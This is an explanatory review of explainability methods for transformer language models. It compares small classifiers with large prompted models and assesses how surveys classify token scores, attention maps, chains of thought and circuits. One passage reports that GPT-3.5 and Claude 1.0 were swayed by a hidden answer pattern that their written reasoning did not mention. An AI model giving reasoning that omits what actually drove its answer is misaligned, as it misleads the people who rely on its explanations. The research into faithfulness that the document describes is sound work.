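# Explaining Transformer Language Models: What the Reviews Cover, and How Small Classifiers and Large Models Differ

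## Small classifiers, large language models and what it means to explain them

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict words from the words around them. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer computes its output by multiplying and adding millions or billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. People can learn almost nothing about why a model produced a particular output by reading those numbers, so researchers in explainability, also called interpretability, look for explanations of a model's behaviour that people can understand.

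One long-standing method scores each input word by how much it contributes to the output. Researchers often hold that these scores explain small models that sort texts into categories quite well, but explain large general models, like those behind ChatGPT, badly. The two kinds of model are built in mostly the same way, though, and the contrast between them combines several differences that don't have to occur together.

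### One sentence through a transformer

The sentence "The film was not bad" is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, because no list of whole words could cover every name, typo and new coinage. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name, whose smaller version, BERT-base, uses 768 numbers per token. The model also adds information about each token's position, since the next step would otherwise ignore word order.

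That next step is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows into the first. Fantozzi and Naldi (2024), in *The Explainability of Transformers*, give the computation in roughly this form:

$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad h_i^{\text{new}}=h_i+W_O\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

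Here $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$; $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values; $d$ is the length of the vectors; and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. If the weight from "bad" to "not" is high, the new vector for "bad" includes the negation, and later steps can treat the pair as mild praise.

BERT-base runs 12 of these attention computations in parallel, and each can learn a different relation between words. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer. BERT-base has 12 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, has 126. After a few layers, every vector combines information from several words, which already makes it difficult to attribute the output to single words.

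Different types of transformer use the top layer's output differently. BERT is an encoder, in which every token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained it by hiding 15% of the tokens in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and having the model predict them. For classification, they put a special token in front of the input and used its final vector, $C$, as a summary of the whole input. A classification layer, which is a matrix $W$ with one row per label, turns that vector into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$, which are the model's final output. With two labels, this layer adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 parameters to a model of 110 million. For the film sentence, the output might be 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative".

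A decoder, the type behind ChatGPT, lets each token attend only to itself and earlier ones, and its last step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their illustration "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the input and runs the network again; once "all" is in place, "the" rises to 0.77. The loop stops when the model outputs a special end token. A reply of 300 tokens is therefore 300 successive predictions, and each depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. (A third type, the encoder-decoder, joins the two halves; its designers had translation and summarisation in mind.)

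### Fine-tuning and prompting

One of the two common ways to get such a model to do a particular job is fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. To make a sentiment classifier, Devlin and colleagues trained the pre-trained BERT for three passes over about 67,000 snippets of film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. This adjusted all the existing parameters and trained a new classification layer from scratch. BERT-base then labelled 93.5% of the test snippets correctly. The resulting model only classifies sentiment, so making a spam filter would take another round of training with other labels.

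Prompting does not change the model's weights. A user types "Is the sentiment of this sentence positive or negative? The film was not bad." and the model continues with an answer, because answers tend to follow questions in its training data. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt often helps. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can help, and the main benefit seems to come from showing the task and the format. The next prompt can ask the same model for a translation or code. Most models that people prompt have also been trained on instructions with sample responses and on human preferences between replies, but that training prepares them for requests in general, not for one set of labels.

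### What "small" and "large" stand for

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, draw a rough line at one billion parameters. Fine-tuning for a single task has worked for models up to about that size, while prompting usually requires larger ones. But the first sentence of their introduction lists BERT as a large language model, alongside GPT-4 and Claude. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, call both BERT and GPT-4 simply "language models", while Barolo observes that since ChatGPT the term "large language model" has mainly meant decoders. A sentence about explaining "large language models" may therefore rest on experiments with a classifier of 110 million parameters, so it helps to check which model the experiments used.

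The parameter count is also just one of five things that tend to change together. It affects the price of running the model, which matters because many explanation methods run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, Roitman (2026) estimates that a specialised model makes a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. He describes these figures as orders of magnitude, and they vary with hardware and input length. The figures for the large model also include generating a written answer where a label would be enough.

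A researcher who suspects that a fine-tuned classifier has learned an unwanted pattern can search its labelled examples for the source. This is harder with a prompted model, which learned from trillions of tokens that its maker has often not disclosed. A classifier outputs a probability for each of a few labels, while a prompted model outputs text of any length. The classification tasks in the BERT paper use a sentence or a pair of sentences as input, whereas GPT-5, released in August 2025, accepted up to 272,000 tokens. An explanation that scores every word would be too long to read for an input of that size.

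The fifth difference is access to the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every number in it. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private but lets outsiders send text in and get text back. Outsiders therefore can't use methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a number in the input changes slightly, because computing a gradient requires the weights.

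These five do not always occur together in real systems. Qwen3Guard is a family of safety filters built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. It comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models. One variant, Stream Qwen3Guard, has classification layers on top. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one layer that labels the user's prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and another that labels each token of a chatbot's reply as it appears.

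The 8-billion-parameter version of this filter is a large model by the one-billion line. Yet when it labels a prompt unsafe, an explanation has to identify which words raised that label's score, just as it would for BERT. The score is a single number, and someone who holds the weights can compute its gradient. Each run takes more compute than a run of BERT, and the model may have learned subtler patterns, but the output to explain has the same form. The 0.6-billion-parameter version does the same job and falls below the line. The family also has a second variant that writes its verdict as text, from which a script extracts the label by pattern matching. This variant has the same sizes and task as the first and differs only in the form of its output.

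The opposite case is a model that writes text but has only around 100 million parameters. OpenAI's first GPT was one, and Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size so that they could compare the two. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) made a much cleaner comparison possible in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained encoders and decoders in matched pairs, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe, so the members of a pair differ only in the direction of attention and in what they learned to predict. Their 150-million-parameter decoder is small, takes little compute to run and is open to inspection. But its output is a string of predictions, like ChatGPT's, so a set of word scores for it has to specify which of those predictions it explains.

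The same pairs help explain why small classifiers are still used. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after Weller and colleagues had trained the decoder on a further 50 billion tokens with an encoder-style objective. BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads in March 2025.

Even a prompted large language model can serve as a classifier when it predicts a single token. If its developer exposes the token probabilities, one can compare those of "positive" and "negative" as the next word and ignore the rest. Anyone who claims that a method fails on large language models should therefore also say which of the five differences causes the failure.

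### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation concerns one output for one input, such as why a classifier called a particular review positive. Word scores are local explanations. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as which layers of BERT carry information about grammar.

They are also usually post hoc, meaning that the method works on a finished model that wasn't designed with explanation in mind. The alternative is a model with a built-in explanation, such as a simple classifier that adds up a fixed weight for every word, +2 for "superb" and −1 for "dull". The sum explains the classifier's output because it is the whole computation. Some researchers treated a transformer's attention weights as a built-in explanation too, since they measure how much of each token flows into another, but later studies cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg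 (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that researchers should test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as they would any other claim.

The same essay supplies the distinction on which most of the later debate turns. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. ("Reasoning process" here means whatever computation led to the output, and implies nothing about thought.)

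An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose engineers attach a second component to a sentiment classifier and train it on human-written explanations. For the film sentence, it outputs "'not bad' is a mild compliment". This reads well, but it would read just as well if the classifier had based its prediction on something else entirely, because the component learned to imitate human explanations and nothing ties its output to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one where the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

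The reverse can also happen. Suppose most of the positive reviews in the training data came from a website that ends each review with "Read more", and the classifier came to rely on those two words. An explanation that puts nearly all the weight on "Read more" would be faithful, but most readers would assume the explanation was wrong. A cue like this, which predicts the label without being a reason for it, is called a shortcut. Real models do behave in such ways. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a case from earlier work in which a question-answering model kept its answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and became more confident after the researchers cut the question down to something meaningless to a human reader.

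Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Checking whether it helps them work doesn't test faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided.

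Testing faithfulness directly is hard, because nobody has a record of the true reasoning process to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests lean on three assumptions, which they set out without vouching for them:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so their explanations should be similar too.
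- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

Word scores depend on the last of these, which is doubtful even for a phrase as short as "not bad", because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

No explanation simpler than the model can match it on every input, so anyone who looks for counterexamples will always find them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness to be judged by degree, and the degree may vary with the model, the task and the individual input. They suggest that the same method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

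## What the reviews of transformer explainability cover

If a method's faithfulness can vary with the model and the task, as Jacovi and Goldberg expect, anyone choosing a method needs to know which ones work on which models. Reviews of the field are the obvious place to look. They cover many methods but group them by different criteria, and readers can easily mistake a review's categories for findings about what works.

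General reviews of explanation in language processing predate ChatGPT. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky et al., 2020) classifies methods by whether they explain one output or the whole model, and by whether the explanation comes from the prediction itself or needs a separate step afterwards. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen et al., 2022) covers only post hoc methods and sorts them by how they communicate an explanation to people. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu et al., 2024) reviews more than 110 methods, with faithfulness as the main focus. None of these reviews divides the methods by model size.

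The first reviews specifically about transformers were small. Fantozzi and Naldi discuss five earlier reviews, the longest of which examined 35 papers. The number of papers on the subject rose sharply in 2023, and larger reviews followed.

### Sorting by task, component or architecture

Zhao and colleagues divide the field by whether a model gets its task through fine-tuning or prompting. For fine-tuned models, they list methods for explaining single outputs and methods for explaining the model as a whole. The first group contains feature attribution (scores for words or tokens), displays of attention weights, explanations by example, and explanations in ordinary language, typically from a separate model. The second group includes probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to find out what information they carry. It also includes the study of single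 neurons, of concepts that people define in advance, and of circuits, which are small parts of a network that together carry out some behaviour.

Most headings in the prompting half instead name things that researchers want to explain: how a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt, why writing out reasoning steps helps, what the later rounds of training add, and why models make things up. None of the headings covers whether token scores work on prompted models.

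Zhao and colleagues describe a study in which researchers put labelled examples from a sentiment dataset into the prompt, flipped the labels and compared the token scores before and after. Flipping the labels tended to lower the scores in smaller models such as GPT-2 and to raise them in large ones such as InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues add that the effect seemed to depend on the task and the kind of change as well as on model size.

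Fantozzi and Naldi searched more systematically. They queried Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "explainability" and "transformers", got 279 results in February 2024, and kept 95 after checking the abstracts and then the full texts. They classify methods by what they use: activations (the values that neurons output), attention weights, gradients, or the effect of perturbing the input. Seven more classes cover methods that combine these.

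Methods that use only attention accounted for the most papers, followed by perturbation methods. Methods that combine activations and attention had the most citations, nearly twice as many as those that use attention alone. Both counts measure popularity, and Fantozzi and Naldi warn that attention is not a synonym for explainability. They also complain that the literature contains little work on evaluating explanation methods.

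Many of their 95 papers also have nothing to do with language, such as those on transformers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays or diseases in photographs of leaves. But the search terms can easily miss research on circuits, because people in that field usually call it mechanistic interpretability.

Palikhe and colleagues sort explanation methods by architecture because, they say, encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders each process information differently. Their overview covers four types of method for each architecture and gives two examples of each type, for a total of 24 methods. Token scores appear under all three architectures. Probing and attention displays appear under encoders and encoder-decoders, while chains of thought (the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer) and circuits appear only under decoders.

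The grid's neatness reflects the choice of examples rather than a finding about which methods suit which models. *From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) reviews generative models such as Meta's LLaMA and treats probing as one of two main ways to analyse a model as a whole. Attention displays aren't limited to encoders either. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists a study that recovered information about multi-step reasoning from the attention patterns of GPT-2 and LLaMA, both decoders.

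### One output, the whole model, or something in between

Several of the newer reviews still distinguish local from global explanations. Luo and Specia class token scores and the analysis of individual transformer blocks as local, and probing and mechanistic interpretability as global. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh et al., 2024) also separates explaining a language model from using one to write explanations. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, its local explanations of a language model include token scores, explanations in ordinary language, chains of thought, and answers grounded in retrieved documents, while its global explanations cover the model's attention heads, its algorithms and the influence of its training data.

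Atakishiyev and colleagues use nearly the same local list, and they also offer a formal definition. Let $f$ be the language model and $x$ the prompt. A local explanation is then a simpler function $g$ that behaves like $f$ on inputs close to $x$, which one finds by solving

$$\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f,g;\mathcal{N}_x)+\lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed explanations, such as all linear models. The first term measures how much $g$ differs from $f$ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$ of the prompt, $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. This describes a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single input.

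The formal definition doesn't cover retrieved documents or a chain of thought, which supplies no function $g$ to compare with $f$. The definition also takes the model's output to be the single most probable next token, whereas a chain of thought is a long string of tokens. So the definition fits some ways of scoring words, and the other items on the list share the same name without meeting it.

Some reviews don't make this distinction. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers only the internal workings of models and organizes its material by what a researcher wants to study, which can be features, circuits or universality. Features are properties of the input that the model's activations encode. For the token "dog", these might be "animal" and "pet". Circuits connect features, and universality is the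 question of whether the same features and circuits appear in other models.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also covers image and video generators, has one chapter on explainability. The chapter groups explanations by whether they draw on the input, the model's knowledge, or its training examples. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) is organised by area of application.

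| Review | Year | Papers covered | Sorts by | Models treated | On model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2023, in a journal 2024 | No total given | Fine-tuning or prompting | BERT to GPT-4 and Claude | Rough line at one billion parameters; older methods unsuitable above it |
| Fantozzi and Naldi | 2024 | 95, from 279 found | Component that the method uses | Transformers for text, images and other data | A closing remark that methods will have to scale |
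| Palikhe and colleagues | 2025 | 24 methods in the overview | Architecture | BERT, GPT, LLaMA and T5 families | Token-level explanations often impractical at hundreds of billions of parameters |
| Luo and Specia | 2024 | No total given | Local or global | Generative models before instruction training | Methods such as SHAP less practical for large models |
| Rai and colleagues | 2024 | No total given | Research task | Transformer language models | Many circuit studies used only toy or small models |
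| Atakishiyev and colleagues | 2025 | 16 studies in the local overview, more in the mechanistic one | Local or mechanistic | BERT to LLaMA and GPT-4 | "Large" means billions of parameters, yet BERT studies are included |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Literature to May 2025 | What the explanation appeals to | Language, multimodal, image and video models | BERT counts as a large language model |

(SHAP is a widely used way of scoring the parts of an input, based on an idea from game theory for sharing out a payoff among players.)

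### Where four explanations end up

A filing system is easier to judge with something to file. The four test items here are common explanations of quite different kinds:

- Integrated gradients scores each input token by adding up gradients while the input changes step by step from a blank baseline to the real text.
- An attention map is a picture of the attention weights between tokens.
- A chain of thought is text from the model itself.
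- A circuit is a claim about which parts of the network compute a behaviour.

| Review | Integrated gradients | Attention map | Chain of thought | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Fine-tuning, local | Fine-tuning, local | Prompting | Fine-tuning, global |
| Fantozzi and Naldi | Gradient plus perturbation | Attention | No class | No class |
| Palikhe and colleagues | Attribution, under any architecture | Encoder and encoder-decoder | Decoder | Decoder |
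| Luo and Specia | Local | Local | No class | Global |
| Rai and colleagues | Outside the field they cover | One of the techniques | Outside the field they cover | A main class |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Local | Local | Local | Mechanistic |
| Yang and colleagues | Input features | Input features | No heading of its own | Knowledge in the model |

Circuits fit worst in the best-known classification scheme, by Zhao and colleagues. They put circuits under fine-tuning, but the work they describe there has little to do with fine-tuned classifiers. It includes studies of two-layer, attention-only transformers, experiments that trace how GPT models recall facts, and an analysis of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

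The same half of the review also covers work in which researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, and researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, traced outputs back to training texts in models of up to 52 billion parameters. So the half meant for models of up to about a billion parameters includes experiments on models 50 to 70 times that size. These methods use a network's internals or its training data, and they don't depend on whether a user fine-tuned the model or prompted it. Zhao and colleagues partly concede this, writing that people also widely use the global methods from the fine-tuning half on prompted models.

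Circuits are also hard to classify as "global" explanations. Luo and Specia describe a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which are the attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. It explains how the model completes any sentence of that form, which is far more than one output but far less than the whole model.

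The reviews classify integrated gradients differently because they disagree about which part of a method defines it. Fantozzi and Naldi count it as a combination of gradient and perturbation because it computes gradients at a series of altered inputs, while most of the others call it a gradient method. Rai and colleagues group it with methods that use only inputs and outputs and so give little insight into a model's internal mechanisms. Integrated gradients does produce only scores for the input, but it needs the model's weights because it computes gradients back through every layer.

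For a person deciding what to try on a closed model, the access a method requires matters more than whether it is local or global. Of Fantozzi and Naldi's four basic classes, only perturbation works without access to the inside of the model. The other three use activations, attention weights and gradients.

Palikhe and colleagues mention integrated gradients mainly as a technique for models other than language models, and do not include it among their 24 methods. But Zhao and colleagues describe researchers who used it on language models and found that the models relied on shortcuts.

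The reviews interpret attention maps in two ways. Yang and colleagues group them with explanations based on the input, which treats the weights as showing which words mattered. Luo and Specia's review presents them as a way to analyze the parts of a transformer block, and Rai and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability broadly enough to include any work that describes a model's internals. A map can accurately record the attention weights and still be a poor guide to which words produced the answer, so readers need to know whether a study presents its map as a record of the weights or as an explanation of the answer.

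Three of the seven schemes do not include chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues treat it both as something to explain, since researchers want to know why it improves answers, and as an explanation that they recommend for prompted models. Palikhe and colleagues treat it only as an explanation. One of their two examples is least-to-most prompting, in which a model splits a problem into easier parts and solves them in order. This technique improves results on mathematical and symbolic problems, but better results do not show that the steps describe how the model reached its answer.

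### The three reasons against the older methods

The claim that the following sections test appears most fully where Zhao and colleagues turn from fine-tuned to prompted models. They write that the growth in scale "renders traditional explanation methods unsuitable", and give three reasons:

- Prompted models rely on reasoning abilities, which makes explanations of single examples much less meaningful.
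- Methods that need a lot of computation quickly become infeasible at hundreds of billions of parameters or more.
- The inner workings of these models are too complex for simple surrogate models to capture.

Each of these reasons can apply to a model without the others. For example, one 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard outputs a safety label through a classification layer. It writes no reasoning steps and has far fewer than hundreds of billions of parameters. Only the point about surrogates clearly applies to it, and that point doesn't depend on the model being prompted, since a fine-tuned model can be complex too.

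Zhao and colleagues then suggest that chains of thought may be a more suitable explanation. They also report an experiment in which researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". This pattern influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. So even if the older methods do fail on large models, that doesn't show that chains of thought work.

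Palikhe and colleagues make a related claim about architecture, that token scores suit encoders particularly well. In their view, encoders learn stable vectors that researchers can analyse reliably because they train on context from both sides, while token scores for decoders have to be adapted because decoders generate one token at a time. This would explain the difference between BERT and ChatGPT without reference to size.

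### How much evidence stands behind them

For the point about reasoning, Zhao and colleagues cite a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt. The researchers swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive texts were labeled "negative" and negative texts "positive". Large models followed the swapped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the words' ordinary meaning. In another test, the labels were words unrelated to the task, and again it was mainly the large models that could learn them.

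This is good evidence that large models use a prompt differently from small ones. But the researchers didn't produce or evaluate explanations of single outputs, so the study can't show that such explanations become less meaningful. One could even argue that they become more meaningful, because if a large model takes its labels from the prompt, particular tokens there influence the output, and there is an influence for token scores to measure.

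Researchers have acted on that idea by applying explanations of single examples to reasoning. In another study that Zhao and colleagues summarise, a team used gradient-based scores to see what changes when a prompt asks for a chain of thought, and found that the influence of the question's tokens became more stable. Whether such scores are faithful is a separate question.

The passage with the three reasons has no citation for the point about computation. The review makes this point more cautiously in its introduction, where it says that gradient methods and SHAP "could demand substantial computational power" for models with billions of parameters. The later passage puts the threshold at hundreds of billions.

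The computation needed to explain a model also depends on the input as well as the number of parameters. Exact SHAP considers combinations of input features, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of features. A long document can therefore make it impractical even on a small classifier. A short input requires far fewer combinations, though each run takes more computation on a large model.

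Palikhe and colleagues repeat the warning about heavy computation without giving measurements. They include attention displays and mechanistic interpretability among the demanding methods, so if the computation required rules out token scores for large models, it may rule out some of the alternatives too. A method that is infeasible now may also become feasible later. In the Anthropic experiments on training data, an approximation made it possible to apply a method that had been demanding even for medium-sized models to a model with 52 billion parameters.

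The argument about surrogates is also an assertion. A local surrogate only has to match the model on small variations of one input, and a very complicated function can be simple in a small region. A linear surrogate might therefore work locally even if, as is plausible, a linear model can't reproduce everything GPT-4 does. Testing this would require measuring whether GPT-4 is simple enough around a typical prompt.

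Even for smaller models, the reviews disagree about how well surrogates work. Fantozzi and Naldi write that LIME, the best-known surrogate method, guarantees a faithful local explanation. Zhao and colleagues report that it lacks local accuracy, because its scores need not add up to the model's output. Local accuracy and faithfulness are different requirements, but "guarantees" is still too strong, because how well LIME fits depends on the model and the region.

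Many of the other faults that the reviews find in token scores are also unrelated to model size, since they already arise with small classifiers. They include the assumption that words contribute independently, some models' confident predictions on nonsense inputs, and the dependence of integrated gradients on a baseline that nobody knows how to choose.

Palikhe and colleagues claim that token scores suit encoders especially well, and they cite an empirical study of explanations for BERT. That study didn't include a decoder, so it can show that token scores work on an encoder but not that they work better on encoders than on decoders. In their introduction, they say that attribution methods are hard to apply to language models because of the models' scale and broad abilities, citing a paper that adapted SHAP to BERT. The review therefore uses BERT both as an example of this difficulty and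 as a model that these methods suit especially well.

One of their own decoder examples also weakens the architectural argument. Progressive Inference, which its developers tested on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 classifiers, relies on the fact that a decoder reads only to the left. At each position, the classification layer can make a prediction from the text so far. A single run therefore gives predictions for a series of shortened inputs with almost no extra computation, and the change from one prediction to the next gives a score for the token just added. However, a prediction halfway through a sentence may differ from what the model would output for a proper input with the rest masked. Still, one-way attention reduces the computation needed for this kind of token score. A fair test of the encoder claim would hold everything except the architecture constant, as Weller and colleagues do with their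 matched encoders and decoders.

Agreement between reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because one review may be repeating another. For example, Luo and Specia write that SHAP becomes less practical for large models, but their source is the review by Zhao and colleagues, so the two reviews don't independently support the claim.

The choice of examples can mislead in the same way, by suggesting that token scores work only on small models. All five token-score studies in the overview by Atakishiyev and colleagues used BERT or close relatives of it, while the studies of written explanations mostly used large generative models. Palikhe and colleagues list a token-score method that has been used on larger models. The method, Attributive Masking Learning, learns which input tokens it can mask without changing a prediction, and its developers used it on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion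 parameters.

Rai and colleagues note that many studies of features and circuits used only toy or small models. They cite the studies in question, which gives this remark more direct support than the reviews' other remarks about size. The findings will carry over if the same circuits recur in larger models; otherwise, every model will need its own investigation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use circuits where token scores fall short, because much of the evidence for circuits also comes from small models.

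Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the main gap near the end of their review, where they write that a comprehensive comparison of explanations between fine-tuning and prompting "remains lacking". They observe that fine-tuned and prompted models can perform very differently when judging whether one sentence follows from another, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. They think this suggests that the two rely on different reasoning, and they ask whether the parts of the text that drive the predictions also differ.

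The existing results can't show how explanations of fine-tuned and prompted models compare, because the two are tested differently, as the review's chapter on evaluation shows. For fine-tuned models, the usual tests remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the prediction changes. For prompted models, the tests evaluate written explanations, for instance by checking whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on a related input. Scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable because they measure different kinds of explanation. To compare the models, researchers would need to give both the same sentence pairs, score the tokens with the same method, and run the same removal test.

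## Who asks for an explanation, and what they need it for

A removal test can show how faithful a set of token scores is, but faithful scores help only if they answer the user's question. Reviews usually describe those questions in broad terms. Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example, list regulatory, scientific, industrial, developmental and social reasons for wanting explanations. These categories are too general to guide the choice of a method. A more practical approach is to define each need by who is asking, what they are asking about, and what they will do with the answer.

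What people need from an explanation depends on what they will do with it, which is easy to overlook. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, one of whom worked on a tool that warns supply-chain managers about late deliveries. A manager can't do much about a delay caused by weather, but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. So the manager needs to know why the delivery will be late, whereas a feature score shows why the model predicted that it would be. The two answers match only if the model relies on the real causes of delays.

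### Why, why not, what if and how

Liao and colleagues sorted the questions people ask about AI systems into types and worked out which explanation methods can answer each type. Suppose a small classifier removes the comment "That referee should be shot" from a news site because it labels the comment a threat. The main types of question would then look like this:

| Type | Someone might ask | What can answer it |
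|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the filter remove this comment? | Scores for the words in the comment |
| Why not | Why didn't it allow this one, when it allowed "That referee should be sacked"? | The words that make the difference between the two results |
| What if | What would it do if the comment said "dropped"? | The filter's output for the changed comment |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would get the comment through? | A similar comment that the filter allows |
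| How | What does the filter look for in general? | A global explanation, such as a ranking of the words it relies on most |

The remaining types concern the training data, the output, the system's accuracy, and how much an input could change without changing the result. The interviews produced 170 questions that users might ask, and 124 of them fitted the list. Some of the others were about how a system changes over time.

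The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" the most important questions. People tend to ask them after a surprise, so even a plain "why" often means "why this, when I expected something else?" Token scores are fairly good for answering that question about a classifier with two labels, because whatever raises the probability of "threat" lowers the probability of "allowed" by the same amount. A free-text reply has countless alternatives, and no method can compare it with the reply a user expected unless the user describes the expected reply.

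Even before ChatGPT, some interviewees were dissatisfied with feature scores. One designer described a sales model for clothing, where LIME might show that an item wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Several who worked on text models said that highlighting keywords was inadequate, and one found that highlighting couldn't explain a surprising error. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because the interviewees all worked for one company, mostly on products for high-stakes decisions, and spoke on behalf of users.

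### Three people and one removed comment

The person who wrote the comment about the referee may want to rewrite it. A local explanation would help, preferably one that shows a small change that would work, such as replacing "shot" with "sacked". To appeal, the writer also needs to know which of the site's rules the comment broke, which word scores don't show. The site may want to say little, because an exact answer also tells people who post real threats which word to disguise.

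A moderator who reviews removed comments has to decide quickly whether each removal should stand, which also calls for a local explanation. If the filter removed "The scene was shot in Rome" and the explanation highlights "shot", the moderator can see what probably went wrong. But the highlight has to be faithful. A method that marks any violent-sounding word would mark "shot" even if something else caused the removal.

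The developer, by contrast, is dealing with complaints that the filter removes too many film reviews. One local explanation might suggest that "shot" is the cause, but it can't show whether the filter wrongly treats the word as a threat in general. The developer needs a global explanation, which could be as simple as averaging the scores for "shot" over thousands of comments. If the filter treats the word as a threat nearly everywhere, the developer can add film reviews to the training data and retrain the filter.

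All three would have the same questions if the site switched to an 8-billion-parameter filter such as Qwen3Guard, because their needs depend on the job the model does. Answering those questions may be harder or take more resources with a larger model.

### What changes with a general assistant

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) discusses how what people need from an explanation changes when a model can do many jobs. Even the model's makers can't fully predict what it will do with a given input, and the same prompt can produce different replies. One company may train the model, another may adapt it, and a user may adapt it further through prompts, so more kinds of people have questions about it, including prompt engineers, readers of the text it helps write, and people mentioned in that text.

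The model may also be only one part of the system. If an assistant buys something through a shopping service, an explanation of the purchase may have to cover which products the shop had, their prices, and how the model chose its request.

Liao and Vaughan write that feature attribution could adequately explain text classification, but that question answering and reading comprehension probably need more complex and abstract explanations. They cite no experiment for this, and they compare tasks, not model sizes.

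A tenant might give an assistant a long lease and ask whether they can end it early. If the assistant answers that they can, with two months' notice, the tenant needs to find the clause that allows this before acting on the answer. This need is local, but the tenant wants to know whether the lease supports the answer, not what caused the model to write it. The model might have relied on typical lease terms and happened to be right, which makes no difference to the tenant as long as the clause is there.

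Links to sources can meet this need, and Liao and Vaughan accept them as a form of explanation. But they cite a study that found that search engines built on language models often produce unsupported statements and inaccurate citations, so the tenant still has to read the clause.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the risks that chatbot users report, only 1.23% of reported risks concerned explainability. Explainability mattered to many users only when the stakes were high and they had to verify an answer. One user speculated that the average user would rather have a summary than all the reasoning. The percentage may understate the need for explanations, because people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to report it.

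A developer who is fixing a prompt needs to know which sentence causes the problem and what wording would prevent it. Suppose a shop's assistant keeps promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer. The developer can't change the model's weights but can change its instructions. A local explanation could help find the sentence that leads to the promise. The new wording also has to work in future conversations, so the developer needs global knowledge of how the model responds to instructions.

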